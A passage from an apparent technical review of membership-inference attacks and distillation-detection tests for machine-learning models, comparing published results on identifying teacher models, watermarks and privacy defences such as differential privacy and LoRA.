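4. For each question, fit one normal distribution to the results of the distilled models and another to those of the independent models.
5. Compute the suspect's probability density under each distribution, take the logarithm of the ratio, and add up the logarithms over all 500 questions.

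If $g_i$ is the suspect's result on question $i$, the total is

$$\Lambda = \sum_{i=1}^{500} \log \frac{\mathcal{N}(g_i \mid \mu_{\text{distilled},i}, \sigma^2_{\text{distilled},i})}{\mathcal{N}(g_i \mid \mu_{\text{independent},i}, \sigma^2_{\text{independent},i})}$$

The p-value comes from ranking the suspect's total among those of the independent models. The table shows how well three measurements separated distilled from independent models, using one question or all 500:

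| Measurement on the teacher's reasoning | AUC, one question | TPR at 5% FPR, one question | AUC, all questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average log-probability | 0.672 | 8.6% | 1.000 |
| Average entropy | 0.672 | 9.8% | 1.000 |
| Share of tokens predicted correctly | 0.635 | 7.3% | 1.000 |

At a strict threshold, testing one question was only slightly better than guessing, but the pooled test made no errors. The error rate is less certain than an AUC of 1.000 suggests, because with 50 independent models the lowest possible p-value is 1/51, or about 2%. Reaching 0.1% would take 999 models.

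Chen and Du also trained suspects on paraphrased reasoning. The total fell when the teacher paraphrased it and fell further when a Mistral model did. With 20 models of each kind, the test still flagged every suspect at a 5% level, but these suspects scored between the two groups. Chen and Du restored a clear separation by training the distilled comparison models on paraphrases as well.

The test was evaluated under very narrow conditions. The main results come from one teacher, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and one base model, Llama-3.2-3B, and the suspects had the same training procedure as the comparison models. All the independent models learned from reference answers. The study therefore doesn't show what result the test would give for a competitor that had distilled a different teacher with a similar style, which is what a suspect is likely to claim in a real dispute.

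The AUCs for one question measure how well that question reveals whether a model was distilled, not whether the question was in the model's training set. Each distilled model had trained on only half of the questions. A student that picked up the teacher's style from other prompts might pass the same test.

### The case for comparing distributions

Li, Ye and colleagues (2025) argue in *Membership Inference Attack Should Move On to Distributional Statistics* that audits of distilled generative models should compare whole sets of records rather than score individual ones. Their evidence comes from image generators, where they test whether a student model reveals its teacher's training data. The student is not trained on those images, so the researchers expect it to retain little trace of any single one.

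They first tried attacks on individual images. Average AUCs were between 0.59 and 0.72 on the teacher but between 0.50 and 0.52 on two students. They then measured the distance between sets with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(A, B) = \overline{k}(A,A) + \overline{k}(B,B) - 2\,\overline{k}(A,B)$$

Here $\overline{k}$ is the average similarity between two images drawn from the sets in brackets. If images within each set have an average similarity of 0.5 and images from different sets 0.4, the squared distance is 0.5 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.2. Li and colleagues train a neural network to measure similarity in a way that separates the student's images from known non-members. They then draw many random subsets and count how often the candidates are closer to the student's images than the non-members are.

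This test had AUCs of at least 0.97, even when only 30% of the candidates were members. Attacks on individual images did much worse, with AUCs from 0.43 to 0.81, even after Li and colleagues pooled the scores. Testing the whole distribution therefore detected signs of membership that pooling existing scores did not. But the test needs a lot of data. Its AUC on one student fell from 0.99 with 5,000 candidates to 0.79 with 1,000 candidates and a smaller pool of non-members.

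Later results on language models weaken the general claim that individual tests fail after distillation. Leaky averaged an AUC of 0.875 on single records, and Yang and colleagues reached 0.941 on single MATH prompts in their best setting. However, these attacks target the student's own training data, which Li and colleagues did not test. The fairest comparison is the experiment with private Dolly records that only the teacher had trained on. Attacks on individual records could detect these through the student, but they caught very few at a 1% FPR, so the case for pooling still holds at that threshold.

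Whether pooling is appropriate also depends on the complaint. Li and colleagues see a privacy advantage in pooling, because a test of a set can't expose an individual's record. They also acknowledge that an artist may have fewer than ten works, or a legal claim about just one. The owner of a single valuable prompt has the same problem.

### Identifying the teacher

An auditor may not have any candidate prompts and only want to know which model a student learned from. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, compare the student with an earlier model from the same family. They send public prompts to several candidate teachers and score each response $y$ by how much more probable it is under the student:

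$$f = \frac{1}{n}\Big(\log \pi_{\text{student}}(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{earlier}}(y \mid x)\Big)$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens in the response. The candidate with the highest average score is the likely teacher. Suppose responses from teacher A score −1.0 per token under the student and −1.2 under the earlier model, while those from teacher B score −1.3 and −1.9. The student finds A's text more probable, but B is the better candidate because its text gained 0.6 instead of 0.2.

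The earlier model is a poor baseline for single prompts, but it works well here because the improvement that all prompts share is part of the evidence about the teacher.

Rawat and colleagues distilled small students from three teachers and kept the 19 that had improved. Their method picked the right teacher out of four candidates for all 19. Using the student's likelihood alone identified the right teacher for only two of the seven Llama-taught students and none of the others. Their method also picked DeepSeek-R1 out of ten candidates for seven public models known to have learned from it. It never identified R1 when they scored only R1's final answers, which is a serious limitation for identifying commercial teachers that hide their reasoning.

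Choosing the best candidate is easier than deciding whether any of them is the teacher, because some candidate always comes first. Rawat and colleagues therefore require the winner's lead over the runner-up to exceed a threshold set on other students. The lead has to be statistically significant on two sets of prompts, with a correction for the number of candidates, and both sets must name the same teacher. To measure false detections, they removed the true teacher from the candidates:

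| True teacher | Students detected | False detections, teacher used in calibration | False detections, teacher new to calibration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1 of 7 | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |

The threshold worked on new students but not reliably on new teachers, so an auditor could not rely on it for a teacher they had never calibrated on. Rawat and colleagues also report p-values as low as $10^{-121}$ for the identification results. These rule out all candidates being equally likely to win on each prompt, but the student could still resemble one candidate for some other reason, such as having learned from a close relative of it.

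### After further training

A developer may train a distilled model further before releasing it. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, audited twelve public models that various groups had built from two students of DeepSeek-R1. They compared Rawat and colleagues' method with SCOUT, their own method, which needs only text. The table shows how many of the twelve each test traced to R1:

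| Prompts | Earlier model from before distillation | Earlier model already distilled | SCOUT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics (OpenMathInstruct) | 12 | 3 | 12 |
| Mathematics (s1) | 12 | 3 | 12 |
| Conversation (OASST1) | 0 | 2 | 12 |
| Conversation (Dolly) | 4 | 2 | 12 |

In the second column, the auditor picks an earlier model that had already learned from the teacher, so subtracting that model's likelihood removes most of the evidence.

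SCOUT replaces each word with its part of speech and counts sequences of three to five of these labels, which gives every candidate teacher a grammatical profile. It then measures how close the student's responses are to each profile, compared with the other candidates' responses. If no candidate stands out, it names none. Jang and colleagues point out that such a result doesn't clear the developer, since later training may have hidden the evidence. SCOUT correctly found that the two models from before distillation did not match R1. But all twelve descendants had the same teacher, so this part of the study can't show how well SCOUT distinguishes between other teachers.

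### Open weights and watermarks

An auditor with access to the student's weights can construct its own test inputs. *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (Shi, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested this on image models. For classifiers, it trained a generator to produce inputs on which the student is confident, then chose the candidate teacher whose predictions had the smallest KL divergence from the student's. With 100 inputs, this method identified the right teacher 87% of the time among four candidates on CIFAR-10 and 75% among three on ImageNet. For text-to-image models, comparing the images generated from an empty prompt identified the teacher of all ten students.

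Error control was weaker. To test a single pair of models, Shi and colleagues checked whether the two models' outputs were statistically dependent. Accuracy at a p-value threshold of 0.05 was 86% with 50 inputs but fell to 80% with 100, even though the AUC rose from 0.91 to 0.94. One likely reason is that unrelated models also respond to the same input in similar ways, and a larger sample makes this dependence easier to detect. The method also became unreliable when the teacher's predictions contributed less than half of the training loss. Shi and colleagues left language models to future work.

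A watermark gives much firmer control over false accusations. In *Watermark Basins*, Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026) generate text from the teacher under its real secret key and under many decoy keys it never used in production. A small separate model turns each collection of text, including the student's, into a gradient, which is the change in weights that would make the text more probable. After removing the directions that unwatermarked models share, the auditor ranks the keys by how closely their gradients match the student's. If the student never learned from the watermarked text, the real key is equally likely to take any rank, so with 999 decoys it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of coming first.

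At an FPR of 0.1%, this test detected 79% of students when the watermark's choice of favoured tokens depended on one preceding token, and 45% when it depended on three. An earlier method, which looked directly for favoured tokens, detected 29% and 1.3% respectively. The teacher's owner has to add the watermark before distillation. Chang and colleagues note that Anthropic has watermarked text from new Claude models since August 2026.

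### From a teacher or a set to one prompt

None of these findings identifies a training prompt. Rawat and colleagues recognised the teacher just as well on mathematics prompts the students had never trained on, and almost as well on programming prompts. In one experiment, 32 training examples were enough to identify the teacher. A provider could therefore prove that a competitor distilled its model even if nearly every prompt in the provider's log was a non-member. A positive result for a whole set doesn't identify the individual members either, since the test can still work when only 30% of the set are members.

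Such a finding does change how likely each logged prompt is to be a member before the auditor tests it. Suppose a provider thinks there is a 10% chance that a competitor distilled its model, and that if it did, it used 1% of the logged prompts. Each prompt then has a 0.1% chance of being a member. With Leaky's average performance at an FPR of 1%, about 4% of flagged prompts would be members. If a separate test establishes that the distillation took place, each prompt's chance before testing rises to 1%, and the share of flagged prompts that are members rises to 32%, so most would still be non-members.

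## Training methods that reduce the leak, and their cost

A hospital that distils a model on its case notes wants membership tests to fail, even though auditors rely on them, because its patients never agreed to let outsiders find out whose records it used. Differential privacy offers a guarantee against every possible test. In the one direct trial on students trained by on-policy distillation, it made the Leaky attack no better than guessing, but it also removed almost all of the student's gain on the most reliable benchmark. LoRA preserves more of the student's gain but gives weaker protection. The other measures researchers have tried do little to reduce the leak.

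### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can change the trained model. The training program computes a separate gradient $g_i$ for each of the $B$ records in a batch, shortens any gradient longer than a limit $C$, and adds random noise to the sum before it updates the weights:

$$\tilde{g} = \frac{1}{B}\Big(\sum_{i} \mathrm{clip}_C(g_i) + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I)\Big)$$

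If the clipping threshold $C$ is 1, a gradient of length 4 shrinks to length 1 and one of length 0.5 stays the same. Adding or removing a record then shifts the sum of the clipped gradients by at most 1, however unusual the record is. The noise added for each weight has a standard deviation of $\sigma C$, which makes a shift of that size hard to detect.

Two numbers, $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) and $\delta$, describe the strength of the guarantee. For any set $S$ of possible trained models,

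$$\Pr[\text{model trained with the record} \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[\text{model trained without it} \in S] + \delta$$

and the same holds with the two models swapped. $S$ can be all the models on which a membership test would flag the record, so the test's TPR can't exceed $e^{\varepsilon} \times \mathrm{FPR} + \delta$. With an epsilon of 2 and a tiny $\delta$, no test with an FPR of 1% can catch more than 7.4% of members. With an epsilon of 8, $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about 2,981, and these two numbers alone would allow a TPR above 99.9%. A fuller analysis of the noise can give a tighter limit, but an epsilon of 8 is still a weak guarantee.

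### Three ways of training the same student

LoRA freezes each original weight matrix $W$ and learns a correction to it, the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + AB$$

If $W$ has 2,048 rows and columns and the rank (the width of $A$) is 64, the two thin matrices contain about 6% as many numbers as $W$. DP-LoRA trains the same thin matrices with clipping and noise.

Lu and colleagues compared full fine-tuning, LoRA and DP-LoRA on Qwen3-1.7B, with a rank of 64 for both LoRA methods and an epsilon of about 8 for DP-LoRA. They trained eight new reference models with each method, which assumes the attacker knows which protection the developer used. The gains are in percentage points over the base model.

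| Subject | Training | Gain | AUC of Leaky | TPR at 1% FPR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | Full | 5.00 | 0.916 | 41.8% |
| | LoRA | 2.50 | 0.646 | 9.8% |
| | DP-LoRA | 1.67 | 0.490 | 1.4% |
| Medical questions | Full | 3.98 | 0.966 | 74.0% |
| | LoRA | 2.46 | 0.787 | 26.8% |
| | DP-LoRA | 0.04 | 0.504 | 2.3% |
| Programming | Full | 0.57 | 0.847 | 43.4% |
| | LoRA | 0.14 | 0.659 | 14.6% |
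| | DP-LoRA | 0.07 | 0.510 | 2.7% |

The gains in the mathematics row are very uncertain, although they make DP-LoRA look like a reasonable trade-off. The test has 30 problems with eight attempts at each, so gains of 5.00, 2.50 and 1.67 points are 12, 6 and 4 extra correct answers out of 240. The programming gains are 8, 2 and 1 extra correct answers out of 1,400. The medical test is much larger, with 1,273 questions. On that test, LoRA kept about 60% of the gain from full fine-tuning, and DP-LoRA kept 1%.

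The medical AUC of 0.504 is less impressive than it looks, because a student that has learned almost nothing has little to leak. The formal guarantee also adds little, because epsilon is high and Lu and colleagues set $\delta$ to one divided by the number of training records, or about 0.2% for mathematics. A program that published one training record at random would satisfy that $\delta$ with an epsilon of zero.

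The main evidence that DP-LoRA protected these records is therefore that the attack failed. It also failed when Lu and colleagues changed its slope or used fewer reference models, with AUCs between 0.486 and 0.540. But they tried only variants of one attack and measured its average success, which could hide a few exposed records, perhaps including that of a patient with a rare disease.

### Does LoRA protect records or just learn less?

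In all three subjects, the LoRA student both learned less and leaked less, so this experiment can't show whether LoRA protects the training prompts or leaks less only because the student learned less. A comparison with a separate mathematics run favours real protection, because Leaky's AUC had already reached 0.726 after 25 steps of full fine-tuning but was 0.646 after 126 steps for the LoRA student. However, Lu and colleagues don't report how much the fully fine-tuned student had improved by step 25.

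Work on ordinary fine-tuning helps to fill the gap. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* compared the two methods on three models trained on news articles:

| Model | TPR at 1% FPR, full fine-tuning | TPR at 1% FPR, LoRA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | 82.6% | 1.5% |
| GPT-2 XL | 98.6% | 7.7% |
| Llama 2 7B | 99.0% | 17.6% |

LoRA reduced the leak in every model, but by less in the larger ones, so a result from a small student may not hold for a large one.

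*SOFT* (2025) trained a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model with each method until both versions performed equally well, to control for how much each had learned. The LoRA version still leaked less, though some attacks continued to work. This is the best evidence that LoRA does more than slow the student's learning, but it is still unclear how much protection it adds.

*Revisiting Privacy, Utility, and Efficiency Trade-offs when Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025) argues that LoRA protects sensitive data without the extra computation that differential privacy needs, and preserves more of the model's general ability. *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* (2025) found that GPT-2 and Llama 3 models tuned with LoRA copied almost no training text. But a model can reveal membership without copying anything, so the finding about copying doesn't answer the hospital's concern.

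*LoRA Provides Differential Privacy by Design via Random Sketching* (2024) shows theoretically that a common form of LoRA is equivalent to training with noisy gradients, which gives it some differential privacy automatically. The medical result above limits how strong any such guarantee could be for that student, because catching 26.8% of members at an FPR of 1% requires $e^{\varepsilon}$ to be at least about 27, or an epsilon of at least 3.3.

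Developers who use LoRA can reduce the leak a little further by adding dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, or by leaving some layers untrained. *LoRA-Leak* (2025) reached a membership inference AUC of 0.775 against LoRA-tuned models under conservative assumptions, then tested four defences. Only these two reduced the leak while preserving the model's usefulness.

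### Private on-policy distillation

In *DP-OPD*, Khadem, Mousavi and colleagues (2026) apply clipping and noise directly to on-policy distillation, with a much stricter epsilon of 2. They expected training on the student's own responses to be especially useful with noise, because noise causes small errors that build up as the student continues its own text, and the teacher can correct them where they occur.

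The teacher stays frozen and the developer never releases it, so running it does not weaken the privacy guarantee. This holds only if the teacher never trained on the private records. Otherwise, the student could inherit traces of those records that the guarantee does not cover.

The experiments distilled GPT-2 Large into DistilGPT-2, which has about a ninth as many parameters, using 1.9 million Yelp reviews and 200,000 patent abstracts. All four students in the table have an epsilon of 2. Lower perplexity is better.

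| Method | Yelp | Patents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Private fine-tuning without a teacher | 48.12 | 41.80 |
| Distillation with noise in both teacher and student training | 46.16 | 41.20 |
| Distillation on synthetic text from a private teacher | 44.15 | 32.43 |
| Private on-policy distillation | 41.68 | 30.63 |

The on-policy method did best on both datasets and was simpler to run. It needed one graphics card for two to four days, while the synthetic-text method used eight cards in several stages. Khadem and colleagues took the results for the other three methods from earlier work instead of rerunning those methods.

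The lead on patents depends on which loss is used. The paper's stated best settings use a mixture of forward and reverse KL throughout. The student generates its own text on about half of the training steps and trains on stored text on the others. But the paper also reports the score of 30.63 for pure forward KL, in a test where the student generated its own text at every step. The mixture scored 32.76 in that test, slightly worse than the synthetic-text method. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

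The table also has no student trained without noise, so it can't show how much privacy itself lowered the student's performance. Khadem and colleagues did not run a membership attack either. Their guarantee is far stronger than the one for DP-LoRA, but nobody has shown that a student can learn difficult reasoning under it.

### Changing the student's design

Cui and colleagues propose five less demanding methods with no formal guarantee. Three simplify the student by narrowing its internal layers, replacing layer normalisation with something simpler, or using a simpler activation function (ReLU). The other two first attack the teacher to find its most exposed training texts. One then lowers the student's scores for tokens from those texts, and the other flattens the student's probabilities for them.

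They tested the methods on three small BERT students and one GPT-2 student. The best combination used ReLU and the two token-based methods, and it lowered the attacks' average accuracy from 48.7% to 39.1%. Cui and colleagues count this as better protection, but an attack that is right less than half the time becomes useful again once the attacker reverses its answers. Applying this correction to each of their nine tests gives a different picture:

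| Students | Average accuracy as reported | With answers reversed where that helps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 48.7% | 72.0% |
| Three methods combined | 39.1% | 80.3% |

An attacker with a few known members could learn when to reverse the answers, so on these figures the changes made the students easier to attack. Even the corrected figures are doubtful, because these tests have the same random thresholds and mismatched non-members as the comparison of published teachers and students. The combination is also a majority vote over attacks on three separate students, rather than an attack on one model that a developer could release. There is little reason to use these methods without results for how well the altered students perform.

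### Stronger penalties and noisy outputs

DIBA relies on movement away from the earlier checkpoint, so a stronger KL penalty on that movement might defeat it. Liu and colleagues tested this on models trained with RLVR. Before training, the 3B model solved 42.2% of test problems and the 7B model solved 43.0%.

| Model and algorithm | Penalty strength | AUC of DIBA | TPR at 0.1% FPR | Test problems solved |
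| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3B, GRPO | 0.001 | 0.712 | 7.3% | 64.8% |
| | 0.01 | 0.672 | 0.3% | 59.3% |
| | 0.1 | 0.649 | 0.6% | 52.6% |
| 7B, GRPO | 0.001 | 0.749 | 8.4% | 82.3% |
| | 0.01 | 0.728 | 12.1% | 77.4% |
| | 0.1 | 0.729 | 12.2% | 70.5% |
| 3B, DAPO | 0 | 0.834 | 15.4% | 84.6% |
| | 0.01 | 0.828 | 12.8% | 83.2% |
| | 0.1 | 0.835 | 15.1% | 81.2% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the penalty helps only when the model stops learning. They cite the 3B model trained with GRPO, whose training reward they say collapsed almost to its starting level. The test results are less extreme, since with the middle penalty that model kept three quarters of its improvement while its TPR fell to 0.3%. That TPR is very uncertain, because the threshold is strict and there are few non-members. The other two models support the conclusion better. The strongest penalty lowered the 7B model's accuracy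 by 12 points and DIBA's AUC by only 0.02.

A likely reason is that the penalty restrains the model's overall movement but, unlike clipping, doesn't limit how much a single prompt can contribute.

Adding noise after training is no more effective. Liu and colleagues perturbed the token probabilities while the model generated its responses, and DIBA's AUC changed by at most 0.015 and sometimes increased. DIBA averages over many tokens and eight responses, so much of the noise probably cancels out. Rewording a model's outputs reduces the evidence in the text but doesn't remove the trace from the weights.

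### Protection from auditors as well as attackers

DP-LoRA's guarantee holds against every possible test, including those a prompt's owner would run. It would therefore protect a developer who used somebody's prompts without permission just as much as it would protect a hospital. The developer would have less reason to take medical prompts, however, if they improved the student by only 0.04 points.

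The owner of a large collection still has some chance of detecting its use in training, because the privacy guarantee weakens as the number of records grows. An epsilon of 2 for one record becomes 20 for ten records together, which is too weak to limit detection in practice. But pooling records helps only if they carry some signal. Even if the AUC of 0.51 on programming were not due to chance, it would take about 7,200 independent prompts to put their average three standard errors above the non-member average, and the programming student was trained on only 8,339.

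The owner of a single prompt has no such advantage. Clipping and noise apply equally to every record, whether or not the developer had permission to use it, so training that hides the use of a patient's record also hides the unauthorised use of a prompt from its owner.
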